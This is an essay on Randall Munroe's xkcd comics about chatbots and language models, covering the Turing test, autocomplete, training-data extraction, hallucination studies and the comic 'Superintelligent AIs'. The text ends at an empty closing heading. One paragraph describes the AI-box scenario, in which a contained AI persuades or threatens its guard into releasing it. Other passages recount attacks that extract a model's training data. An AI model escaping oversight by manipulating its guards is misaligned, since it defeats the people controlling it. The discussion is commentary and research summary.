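# Randall Munroe's xkcd comics on chatbots and large language models since 2022

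## Chatbots and the Turing test in xkcd before ChatGPT

xkcd is a webcomic about science, mathematics and computing that the American cartoonist Randall Munroe has published since 2005. Most of the strips are black-and-white drawings of stick figures, and a new one appears every Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Munroe started by scanning pages from old graph-paper notebooks, posted the first drawings on the blogging site LiveJournal in September 2005, and opened xkcd.com on January 1, 2006. According to Explain xkcd, a wiki that fans write without any tie to Munroe, the name stands for nothing: he wanted a string of letters that nobody could pronounce or mistake for an acronym. Readers who hover over a comic see an extra line called the title text, usually a second joke or a comment. Chatbots, programs that converse in text, have turned up in the strip since 2007, fifteen years before OpenAI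 released ChatGPT.

Characters in xkcd don't necessarily express Munroe's opinions. The clearest example is #603, "Idiocracy," which is included in *Game Theory*, a copy of the fan wiki's transcripts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI data. Cueball, as fans call the plain round-headed figure who sometimes stands in for Munroe, praises the film *Idiocracy* and its premise that intelligence is declining because the wrong people are having children. Another man agrees at length, then says that everything he just said was wrong and spends the rest of the strip arguing against Cueball, so quoting Cueball's view as Munroe's would reverse the comic's meaning.

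Three kinds of evidence bear on what Munroe thinks, and they deserve different weight. The weakest is what a comic depicts, which shows little more than that he found a situation funny or worth drawing. The title text is better evidence when Munroe is plainly the speaker. In #1048, "Emotion," it ends with a bracketed note, reproduced in Explain xkcd's *1048*, that points readers to the background of his comics about his fiancée's cancer and adds, "She's doing well." In other comics a character is still speaking in the title text, so the wiki's general description of these lines as Munroe's commentary is too broad. The best evidence is what he has said in his own voice in blog posts, talks and interviews. There is little of this on chatbots from these early years, and some of it is joking too.

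### The imitation game and its extra credit

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. He began with a three-person game, described in *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with an unseen man and woman, and the man pretends to be the woman. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the now standard version, a person and a machine both try to persuade a judge that they are the human, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably pick the person. Turing also forecast that by around 2000, judges would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that these figures, often given as the pass mark, are not part of the criterion.

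The caption of Munroe's single-panel comic #329, "Turing Test" (2007), offers "extra credit" to those who "convince the examiner that he's a computer," according to the transcript on Explain xkcd's *329*. Below the caption, Cueball, the examiner, sits typing. He concedes that the other party makes some really good points, and then that he is "not even sure who I am anymore."

In the ordinary Turing test, the judge answers a question about somebody else, and the machine wins if the answer is wrong. The machine in the comic can presumably do this already, since it is trying for extra credit, which it earns by making the judge wrong about himself, a subject on which he has better evidence than anyone else. The comic shows the judge giving way but none of the machine's words, so the reader can't tell whether the machine is clever. This places the weakness in the judge, where most discussion of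 the test had placed it in the machine. The title text ("Hit Turing right in the test-ees") is a pun that expresses no opinion, so this reading rests on the drawn scene. The scene shows that Munroe saw a joke in the suggestibility of examiners in 2007, but not whether he held a considered view about the test.

The joke had some basis in fact. In a comment on *Our love was real!* (2009), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, Joe Fineman quoted a journal entry from November 1991 about a Turing-test contest at Boston's Computer Museum. None of the six programs fooled Fineman, but Fineman mistook one of the two humans for a program. One of the "pretty clunky" programs still fooled five of the judges. In June 2014, when news spread that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed the test, a commenter on Language Log's *Unfair Turing Test handicaps* (2014) linked to #329.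 Another commenter, Ray Dillinger, who had written chatbots professionally, wrote that it was "ridiculously easy to fool human judges."

### Spam bots as partners and commenters

In #632, "Suspicion" (September 2009), a man's online partner, Lisa, turns out to be a spam bot, an automated account that exists to advertise. She fools him without his having agreed to judge anything. She is exposed by a CAPTCHA-type test, a web form with distorted letters to copy out. Explain xkcd's *2228* expands the acronym as "Completely Automated Public Turing tests to tell Computers and Humans Apart." *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* notes that people often call it a reverse Turing test because a machine does the judging.

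Lisa can keep up a courtship but cannot get through a web form. Commenters at Language Log pointed out that software in 2009 had the opposite problem, with conversation harder than CAPTCHAs. One said that software aimed at a particular CAPTCHA could already break most of those in use. Shalom Lappin, a judge at that year's Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test competition, wrote to the blog that none of the judges had any difficulty telling human from program after the first or second turn.

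The bot speaks the title text of xkcd's *Suspicion*, so it would be a mistake to read it as Munroe's opinion. After being rejected, the bot promises to cry into a pint of a named brand of ice cream and then play a named company's games, with a link after each. Munroe did comment in his own voice on the comic's blog, in a passage quoted by Language Log. "Bots can handle thousands of connections at once," he warned, so nobody knows who else an internet partner is chatting with. Although his next sentence is a pun about a Turing test coming back positive for chlamydia, the point about numbers is a real one, because a program doesn't have to divide its day among victims as a human swindler does.

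In January 2008, on xkcd's blog (2008), Munroe introduced ROBOT9000, a chat moderation program he had built with a friend. The comic's main chat channel, #xkcd, then had about 250 people in it, and the program ran in a separate experimental channel, #xkcd-signal. It blocked any line that repeated an earlier one, regardless of who sent it. Munroe called this "enforced originality (in a very narrow sense)" and presented it as a way to reduce the noise that large communities produce.

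In #810, "Constructive" (2010), he takes that idea to its conclusion. Spammers' bots learn to write helpful comments, and the outcome counts as a success. A forum reader who posted the strip when it was new, under the title *appropriate comic*, described it as spam seen "from an ecosystem perspective, in which the problem is the solution." Outside the Beltway's *Constructive Blog Comments* reproduces the title text, in which somebody starts to worry about people who will be shut out because they are "terrible at making helpful and constructive" comments, then breaks off with "oh." The same idea came up that winter under Language Log's *The case of the missing spamularity* (2010), a discussion of whether the contest between spammers and filters would produce smarter bots. Thomas Westgard suggested that once spam became interesting and well targeted, people would stop calling it spam and call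 it an "information service" instead.

Language models, programs trained on text to predict what comes next, have since made such comments easy to produce. The blog post *The future of comments is lies, I guess* (2025) describes machine-written comments that make a plausible remark and slip in a link. In ravenical's forum thread *Xkcd: Suspicion* (2026), a reader reports seeing generated answers on Reddit that end by mentioning the poster's product, and says #632 had once "sounded like pure science fiction." These are anecdotes, but they suggest a problem that #810 leaves out. A useful comment can still be meant to sell something, and a site that grades comments only on usefulness will let it through.

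### Cleverbot and five minutes of conversation

By 2011, many xkcd readers had tried the chatbot Cleverbot. It saved what its users typed and, roughly, replied by finding earlier exchanges that resembled the current one and reusing what a person had said at that point. Single lines could sound human because humans had written them, but consecutive replies might not fit together, since they could come from different people in different moods talking about different things.

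In #948, "AI" (2011), a woman asks a friend about a recording of two Cleverbots in conversation. Her laptop plays the line "I am not a robot. I'm a unicorn." The friend finds it hilarious but says, in xkcd's own transcript, that it is "just clumsily sampling a huge database of lines people have typed," and that such programs have a long way to go. The woman replies that computers can play chess and drive across a desert but "can't hold five minutes of normal conversation," and wonders whether someone has built an attendee of Burning Man, the festival in the Nevada desert. The title text adds that "they both react poorly to showers." The Explain xkcd wiki's page *948* mistakenly traces the recording to a stream of a conversation between two Google Home speakers, which Google did not sell until 2016. The error is a reason to be careful about relying on the wiki for anything beyond transcripts.

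The friend's account of Cleverbot is accurate and nothing else in the strip undercuts it, so it is slightly stronger evidence than a stray line of dialogue. It also suggests how a program could accomplish the feat in #329 by accident. A commenter on Explain xkcd recalled in 2013 that Cleverbot "constantly insists that you are a robot." If users kept accusing it of being a machine, it would have stored the accusation and repeated it to other users. Another commenter doubted that Munroe had Cleverbot in mind in 2007, and there is no evidence that he did.

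### The test since 2025

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen also set a five-minute limit in the experiment that ended the long run of failures. They first circulated the study in 2025 as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a replication. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 paid workers from the online platform Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator wrote to a person and a program on a split screen, then said which was the person. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

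Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B with two sets of instructions. The short version described the game and asked the model to convince the interrogator that it was human. The longer version added the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen also tested GPT-4o with the short instructions, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. A model passes if interrogators can't tell it from a human, but careless guessing would give the same result, so they included ELIZA as a check. Spotting it would suggest that interrogators were at least paying attention.

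| Share of games in which the interrogator took the program for the human | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

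Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human in 73% of its games overall, far more often than they picked the actual human. The fifteen-minute column comes from the replication, which had 205 new participants and 396 games. The replication used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Its games had nearly three times as many messages, but this did not help the interrogators.

Without the persona, neither GPT model did significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen answer that every program needs some instructions, which seems right. But they concede that the human witnesses had no such coaching and might have matched the models if told to play the same slangy nineteen-year-old.

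Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the Turing test in Finnish and let the model, ChatGPT 5.2, write its own role instructions. They had predicted that the model would fail. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The sample is too small to rule out a modest advantage for the judges. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 exchanges and were right in two of them. Speech is still harder for machines than text. In a preliminary test with spoken dialogues in *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified about 73% correctly.

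Passing the test shows that a model with suitable instructions can be mistaken for a human stranger in a short typed conversation. People disagree about whether it also shows intelligence. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds some who infer thinking from the pass, some who accept the pass but deny the thinking, and some who deny that any language model has passed. Jones and Bergen treat the test mainly as a measure of humanlikeness, specifically of how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they did not think an AI would be so rude.

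This is close to the situation in #329, where the examiner's beliefs decide the result, and a later study of the same conversations strengthens the parallel. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave 557 pairs of the transcripts to machine judges. The human interrogators had been right in 55% of these pairs, while Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78% and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, in 89%. The transcripts contained evidence that people missed, much as Lisa's partner does in #632 until a machine checks her. The machine judges also made mistakes. Opus fell from 96% to 59% when the witness used a persona, and GPTZero scored only 59% against ELIZA, which Opus caught every time. Hager and colleagues also caution that the best judges were released after the models they judged and may have been trained on those models' writing.

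## Predicted text and wrong answers in the comics of 2014 to 2021

Cleverbot reused whole lines that people had typed. Munroe next joked about phones' predictive keyboards, which, like language models, build a sentence one word at a time. For example, a phone's owner might have typed "see you at" ten times, followed six times by "the," three times by "home" and once by "work." The keyboard divides each count by ten to get probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and offers "the" first. If the owner accepts, it looks up what usually followed "at the," perhaps "gym," and offers that. Tapping the first suggestion each time produces "see you at the gym," whether or not the owner plans to go.

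Such a program depends entirely on the text it was built from. The Pudding (2019), a site that publishes visual essays, built predictors from four celebrities' tweets and used each one to predict the others' tweets. Counting also works badly when the program uses only the previous word or two. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and the same sentence about a man. A program that uses only "out of" has to treat both sentences alike, so if they are equally common it gets "her" or "his" wrong at least half the time. Using more of the preceding words helps, but the amount of text needed grows exponentially with the number of words used.

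Language models replace the table of counts with a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers. The network uses all the preceding text that fits in its input to compute a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the numbers to make the word that actually came next more probable, usually by reducing a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of that word's probability. A probability of 0.6 gives a penalty of 0.51, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3. The program writes by picking a word using these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

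Munroe knew how simpler text predictors worked. The title text of #1068 (2012), reproduced in explain xkcd's *Swiftkey*, is a complaint that a phone keyboard's "Markov chain-style text model" produced "Massachusetts Institute of America." A Markov chain text model chooses each word using only the last word or few words, and "America" often follows "of."

In #1427, "iOS Keyboard" (September 2014), Munroe typed the openings of famous film lines into an iPhone and let Apple's new keyboard finish them. In explain xkcd's transcript, Dorothy tells her dog, "Toto, I've a feeling we're not going to the gym today." The comic's title text gives three more "actual results," including "They may take our lives, but they'll never take our [money]."

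The comic's technical claim is that the keyboard continues with what people commonly type, even in the middle of a famous quotation. 9to5Mac, a site about Apple products, called the examples genuine but warned that results vary by user. Apple, quoted in The New Atlantis, said that suggestions draw on "your past conversations and writing style." In 2024 an anonymous reader of the fan wiki tried the nine lines again on iOS 17, and none matched the original film line. For example, revenge became a dish best served "with a little bit of salt."

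The claim doesn't apply to large language models, although they too predict the next word. Famous lines appear many times in their training text, which makes the right ending very probable. Kalai and colleagues also reject the idea that models say false things because they work word by word. They point out that human speakers produce one word at a time too.

### A secret in the autocomplete

In #2169, "Predictive Models" (June 2019), Cueball types "Long live the revolution. Our next meeting will be at" and presses tab. The program completes the sentence with the docks at midnight on June 28. "Aha, found them!" he says, according to the transcript in explain xkcd's *Predictive Models*. In the title text, the revolutionaries use the same trick on the authorities and call off a meeting. The caption states that a predictive model trained on its users' input "can leak information in unexpected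 ways." No character speaks the caption, so it is better evidence of Munroe's opinion than anything Cueball says.

The table of counts shows why this could work. If only one person has ever typed a certain phrase, and only once, the program gives whatever came next a probability of 1. The trick requires a program that pools many people's typing, because a keyboard that learns only from its owner can't reveal anyone else's secrets.

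Some of the wiki's readers tried it. Google suggested "comic con 2018" as the meeting place, but that event was already over. Another reader used Talk to Transformer, a website that ran a language model, and got a date, a time and a full street address. The output alone doesn't show whether the model copied that address or made it up, so a proper test has to compare the output with the training text.

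Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues did this in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They generated 600,000 samples with OpenAI's GPT-2, picked out 1,800 that looked memorized, and confirmed that 604 of them appeared word for word in the training data. Of these, 46 contained the names of people outside news stories and 32 contained contact details. Some appeared in only one training document, which is close to the situation in the comic.

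Later models also leaked training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. After a while it stopped and sometimes produced passages from its training data instead. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200 in fees.

### Stirring the pile

In #1838, "Machine Learning" (May 2017), a man with a paddle stands on a heap that has a funnel for data at one end and a box of answers at the other. "You pour the data into this big pile of linear algebra," he tells Cueball, according to explain xkcd's transcript. When Cueball asks what happens if the answers are wrong, the man replies, "Just stir the pile until they start looking right." The comic's title text adds that the pile gets mushy as it soaks up data, "so it's technically recurrent," a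 pun on recurrent neural networks, in which earlier inputs affect how the network handles later ones.

"Linear algebra" is a fair description of a neural network, which mostly multiplies its input by grids of numbers, with a simple nonlinear step between multiplications. Stirring is a less accurate description of training, which follows a rule that reduces a measured error. But the rule works without anyone knowing why a particular answer was wrong, and it moves the network toward answers that score well, whether or not they are true.

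Hallucinations are false statements that language models present as fact. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. They trace such errors to two stages of training.

The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one from others, and for every right date there are 364 wrong ones that look just as plausible. Kalai and colleagues connect writing to an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid, with a test set that is half valid statements and half errors. They prove that

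error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of plausible errors, so |V|/|E| is tiny for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. A model that can't distinguish right birthdays from wrong ones will therefore generate many wrong ones, even if its training text contains no mistakes.

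The number of errors depends on how often the facts appear in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays there appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This builds on Alan Turing's method of using the share of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. Hallucination is still avoidable. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a fixed list of answers that otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

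Proofs of this kind also depend on what counts as false. In an earlier version of the theory, described in *Innovation* (2026), a fact is a statement that the source documents could contain. By that definition, a true statement missing from Wikipedia would be a hallucination for a model trained on Wikipedia.

The second stage, post-training, is supposed to turn the text predictor into a reliable assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this because they reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and both wrong answers and "I don't know" earn zero, a model with a 20% chance of being right averages 0.2 points by guessing, which is better than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer loses one point, the guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and admitting ignorance is better. With that penalty, guessing improves the average score only when the model's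 confidence is above 50%. With a penalty of nine points, its confidence must be above 90%.

Nine of the ten popular tests they examined marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know." Some used language models as graders, which may pass a wrong answer that sounds good. This closely resembles the method in Munroe's 2017 comic "Machine Learning," where a character says to stir the pile until the answers start looking right.

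The arithmetic is sound, but Kalai and colleagues did not retrain a model under different scoring to show that it would hallucinate less. Three of the four work at OpenAI, and blaming the field's tests is convenient for a company that decides for itself what to train its models to do.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test that does penalize errors. When the firm launched *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The net score in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts refusals as zero. A separate "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all.

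| Model | Hallucination rate, fall 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Command A+ | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |

The figure for Opus comes from the firm's post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and the one for Astra from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

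The choice of scoring can change which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, 68%, but its net score was only 46, which implies that it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54. Its published figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, so it guessed much less often than Fable.

Rates from different tests are hard to compare. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% about three hours later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). That month, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for the same model on the earlier version of its test.

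Readers have since applied #1838 to chatbots. When ChatGPT malfunctioned in February 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, wrote in *ChatGPT has gone berserk* that "we are still living in the age of machine learning alchemy" and credited xkcd with capturing it in an old cartoon. A commenter on explain xkcd identified the cartoon as #1838. Munroe drew it five and a half years before ChatGPT existed, so it can't be his comment on that program. Marcus also wrote that nobody yet knew the cause of the malfunction, so he couldn't have known whether the comic fit this case.

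### Generated data

In #2494, "Flawed Data" (July 2021), Cueball announces that all his team's data is flawed, and three panels show possible responses. The "good" one is to doubt the conclusions, and the "bad" one is to do lots of math and decide that the data is fine. In the "very bad" one, the team has "trained an AI to generate better data" (transcribed in explain xkcd's *Flawed Data*). According to the comic's title text, they trained it to make data that looked convincing, and "we have to admit the results look convincing!"

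The claim that data made this way can look better than the original without containing any new information about the world is right for Cueball's team. The program has only the flawed measurements to learn from, and it is trained to produce data that resembles good data, whether or not it is accurate. Language models have a similar problem. Kalai and colleagues list "garbage in, garbage out" among the causes of hallucination, since models repeat errors from their training text. They also argue that even clean text leads to some errors, so a model trained on another model's output may pick up mistakes that no human made. FlowingData's *AI feedback loop to nowhere* (2024) describes an illustration by Aatish Bhatia of *The New York Times*, in which letters and numbers get fuzzier with each generation.

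As a general rule about machine learning, though, the joke would be too strong. Commenters on the fan wiki pointed out that engineers often add artificial examples to their training data on purpose. This can work when something outside the generator checks the examples, as when a calculator checks sums. Cueball's team has no such check and would have to measure again to get one.

### A research team and five years

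#1425, "Tasks" (September 2014), is about which problems are hard for computers in the first place. Cueball asks a programmer for an app that checks whether a photo was taken in a national park. She says that she needs a few hours, since the app only has to look up the phone's location on a map. He then asks it to check whether the photo shows a bird. "I'll need a research team and five years," she replies in the transcript in explain xkcd's *Tasks*. According to the caption, computer scientists can struggle to make clear to others what separates "the easy and the virtually impossible." In the title text of xkcd's *Tasks*, Munroe recalls that in the 1960s Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, expected students to solve a similar problem in one summer, and adds that "we're still working on it."

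The estimate was already too long. Within a month the photo-sharing site Flickr released PARK or BIRD, a web tool that did both jobs. Flickr did need a research team, as the programmer had predicted, and that team had spent about a year training neural networks to recognize more than 1,000 kinds of things. The first layers of these networks might detect lines and corners, later layers might detect eyes and beaks, and a final step decides whether the picture contains a bird.

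The programmer Simon Willison marked the comic's tenth anniversary on his blog in September 2024 (*13 posts tagged "xkcd"*), writing that recognizing a bird had gone "from PhD-level to trivially easy." In December 2025 he published *Is it a bird?*, a tool that does this in a web browser without uploading the photo.

Willison thought the caption still held, and that language models had "made this even worse" because it is so hard to guess what they can do reliably. He called them "terrible at maths" and unable to look up facts reliably. The remark about maths is now about as outdated as the comic's bird example, and how reliably language models look up facts now depends a good deal on the model.

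He also described someone who didn't understand why a small app written by the chatbot Claude couldn't analyze images when Claude itself could. A browser security setting had stopped the app from contacting a language model. A beginner couldn't have known from the request that this would be the hard part.

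## What xkcd has published on language models since 2022

#2635, "Superintelligent AIs," appeared in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Three small white lumps float in the air above Cueball and Megan, the fans' name for a woman who often appears with him. The lumps are the AIs, and each is in the middle of a lecture. In the transcript in explain xkcd's *2635*, the center one is explaining that "Turing intended his test as an illustration of the..." when the line breaks off. The left one wants to know what would follow if an AI in a box told a human something. In the right one's scenario, "the runaway trolley has three tracks." According to Munroe's caption, AI researchers created all of the superintelligent AIs, so "what happened shouldn't have been a surprise."

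The box comes from a thought experiment about controlling a dangerous AI. The AI runs on a computer with no connection to other networks, so it can affect the world only by talking to the people who guard it. The worry is that it could talk a guard into releasing it. A passage that a reader posted in *xkcd thread*, a discussion on the Straight Dope message board, lists some methods, such as befriending a guard, offering a recipe for perfect health, or threatening the guard's family. The AIs in the comic are already outside the box, though one of them is still discussing it.

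Explain xkcd's editors write that the AI box is partly based on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, and one forum reader also took the line as a reference to the Chinese room. But the two thought experiments are about different problems. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following rules for matching symbols to produce replies that Chinese speakers find sensible. He concluded that a program could hold a conversation without understanding any of it. The AI box is about containment, which fails if the AI persuades its guard, whether or not the AI understands its own argument.

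In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Philosophers keep changing the details because people's answers change with them. As a commenter on explain xkcd pointed out, people are more willing to pull a lever than to push a man off an overpass into the trolley's path, though either act kills one person to save five. The problem also comes up in debates about self-driving cars, which might have to choose between their passengers and pedestrians. Munroe's AI is designing a new version of the problem instead of trying to solve it.

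A reader of the wiki had GPT-3, an OpenAI language model of the time, complete the three unfinished lines. In its completions, "there was no AI in the box," the trolley has three tracks "and the AI is on one of them," and Turing intended his test as an illustration of the "limitations of machines." The last completion is fluent but nearly the opposite of the truth, since Turing spent much of his 1950 paper answering arguments that machines could never think.

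### Mockery or doubt

The title text reverses a line from the film *Jurassic Park*, in which the mathematician Ian Malcolm complains that the park's scientists were so preoccupied with whether they could bring back dinosaurs that they never asked whether they should. In Munroe's version, the scientists worried about whether they should and "didn't stop to think if they could."

The comic is mostly a joke about AI researchers. The machines have picked up their makers' favorite topics and manner of speaking. None of them responds to the others, and neither Cueball nor Megan speaks. One reader on the Straight Dope board thought the point was that AIs trained only by AI researchers learn "how to be AI researchers." Another asked whether an AI indistinguishable from an AI researcher would pass or fail the Turing test.

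The caption also depends on readers expecting something worse. "What happened" sounds like a reference to a disaster, and superintelligent AI in fiction usually causes one. One forum reader thought the AIs had taken over the world and were "now endlessly talking at humans."

Munroe's explanation, that AIs resemble the people who build them, is only partly true of language models. Their makers choose the training text and decide which answers to reward, but other people wrote most of that text.

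The title text could also mean that researchers have spent years on the ethics of a machine nobody knows how to build. This reading fits the words well but the drawing badly, because someone there has built three. Explain xkcd's editors prefer a milder reading, that researchers spent too much time arguing about whether to create AI and too little trying to create it.

It also isn't clear who is speaking in the title text. Malcolm says "your scientists" to the owner of the park, and an AI might say the same to a human, so the line is weak evidence of Munroe's own opinion. The caption and the drawing both support the joke about researchers, but only the title text suggests doubt that superintelligent AI is possible, which isn't enough to establish that Munroe held that doubt in 2022.

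Munroe still teases scientists about their fixations. In the title text of "Aperiodic Table" (May 2026), he writes that when scientists invent new layouts for the periodic table, it usually means "they don't have enough enrichment in their enclosures."

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

That same June, Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly claimed that Google's LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) was sentient, meaning it could have feelings and sensations. He published a long conversation with it as evidence. Google rejected the claim. Explain xkcd's editors write that the comic "may have been inspired" by the dispute, but they cite nothing from Munroe.

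The wiki's readers argued about LaMDA at length under the comic. One was impressed that the conversation stayed coherent, when most chatbots seemed to forget what somebody had said five seconds earlier. Another linked to an article in which the same chatbot gave different answers depending on how the questions were worded, which counts against a consistent mind behind the replies. This is a serious objection to Lemoine's evidence, because an interviewer who asks a text predictor about its feelings is likely to get an answer about feelings whether or not it has any.

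Another commenter, Somdudewillson, took a position between the two. Somdudewillson wrote that the model itself was almost certainly not sentient, but that it might have to learn a loose model of a humanlike mind to continue a text about a character. Someone else thought the argument was hopeless until people agreed on a definition of sentience, since a motion sensor would count as sentient under some dictionary definitions.

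Very little of this dispute appears in #2635. According to one of the commenters, LaMDA had said that being turned off would be like death. Munroe's AIs never mention feelings, and nobody in the comic asks whether they have any. Munroe had also used the same material in 2014, long before Lemoine's claim, in #1450, "AI-Box Experiment," and #1455, "Trolley Problem." The timing makes a connection plausible, but he could have drawn #2635 without having heard of LaMDA.

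### The comics since ChatGPT

Munroe published about 625 xkcd comics between OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and late November 2026, when *Tiny Squirrels* (#3330) came out. The one clear example of a comic about language models is "Disclaimer" (#3126, August 2025), which deals with the suspicion that a person's writing is AI-generated. The record is too patchy to rule out others.

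The archive page of xkcd gives the titles of the 527 comics that followed #2635, up to about the start of November 2025. None contains "AI," "chatbot" or "language model." In the six years before that, Munroe had used "AI" in five titles:

| Comic | Title | Year |
|---|---|---|
| #1696 | "AI Research" | 2016 |
| #2237 | "AI Hiring Algorithm" | 2019 |
| #2265 | "Tax AI" | 2020 |
| #2451 | "AI Methodology" | 2021 |
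| #2635 | "Superintelligent AIs" | 2022 |

At that pace he would have used it about three more times by November 2025. He didn't use it at all, which could easily be chance but is a little surprising because AI was in the news far more in those years than before.

Some later titles come from subjects related to language models. "Deepfakes" (#2650, July 2022), which predates ChatGPT, is named after realistic fake images and recordings made with AI. "K-Means Clustering" (#2731, January 2023) is named after an old statistical method for sorting data into groups. "AlphaMove" (#3045, January 2025) resembles the names of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, game-playing programs from the AI company DeepMind. None of these titles refers to a language model, though the comics themselves might.

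Titles are a poor guide to which comics are about AI, since one of those comics is called "Disclaimer". The dialogue is hard to search because it is part of the drawing. xkcd used to include a transcript in each comic's data file, but according to explain xkcd, the last comic to get one was #1674, in 2016. Official transcripts reappeared with #3093, in May 2025, as descriptions attached to the images Munroe posts on Bluesky. Nearly 400 comics came out between ChatGPT's release and that point, and readers have to rely largely on fans' transcripts for their dialogue.

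Eight keyword searches, for terms including "AI," "chatbot," "LLM" and "ChatGPT," found no comic on the subject later than #2635. They also missed "Disclaimer," so the lack of results is weak evidence that there are no others.

The evidence is thinnest for the most recent year. Munroe published about 168 comics between the start of November 2025 and late November 2026. A feed listing from xkcd (2026) has the title texts of 19 of them, dated from March 2 to June 8, a little under half of what he published in those weeks. None of these title texts mentions AI. Their subjects include electric vehicles, board games, rocket countdowns and, in a physics joke for "Tiny Squirrels", why empty space isn't full of squirrels.

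Twenty comics are too few to rule much out. If one in twenty of Munroe's comics that year had been about AI, or about eight in all, a random sample of twenty would still include none of them about a third of the time. Title texts can also leave out a comic's subject, so even these twenty might include a joke about AI in the drawing.

### Munroe in his own voice

TED's *Randall Munroe answers your wildest questions* (2022) is an interview with Munroe from October 27, 2022, about a month before ChatGPT's release. The host, Steven Johnson, mentions the "artificial intelligence revolution" while introducing the show, but neither he nor Munroe brings it up again. They discuss *What If? 2*, in which Munroe uses real calculations to answer readers' absurd questions.

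Munroe comes closest to the subject when he answers a question about how big a smartphone would be if it used vacuum tubes, the bulky components of early computers. He says it would be the size of a couple of city blocks and get hot enough to melt its way into the ground. The phone would still work in principle, he explains, because a machine that can do a small set of basic operations "can solve any problem that any other computer can," given enough time and memory. This is a standard result in computer science, but it doesn't settle whether thinking is a problem that computers can solve, and Munroe doesn't say that it does.

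He says more about what makes an answer trustworthy. One reader had asked whether humanity has produced enough paint to cover all the land on Earth. Munroe began by supposing that everyone has two rooms to paint, with 50 square meters of surface in each:

8 billion people × 100 m² = 800 billion m²

The Earth has about 150 trillion square meters of land, nearly 200 times as much, so the answer would still be no even if his guess about the rooms were far off. He then made a separate estimate from the amount of paint that stores would need to stock, and checked both estimates against a report on the paint industry. The total came to roughly the area of the United States or Canada. He told Johnson that errors in rough estimates tend to cancel out, and that often "you don't necessarily need to know the answer," only whether it is bigger or smaller than some other number.

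Munroe also distinguished questions that have answers, even if nobody knows them yet, from questions people can argue about forever, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich. He said he enjoyed moving things from "frustrating semantic arguments" to "cool facts about the universe."

That preference is consistent with #2635, which came out four months earlier. Its AIs lecture on questions that people have argued about for decades, while the title text is about scientists who never checked whether they could do the thing. But Munroe was talking to Johnson about paint and sandwiches, so applying his remarks to AI research is an inference. The interview also predates ChatGPT, so it can't show what he thought of chatbots afterward, though he may have said so elsewhere.

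## "Disclaimer" and the suspicion that a person's writing is AI

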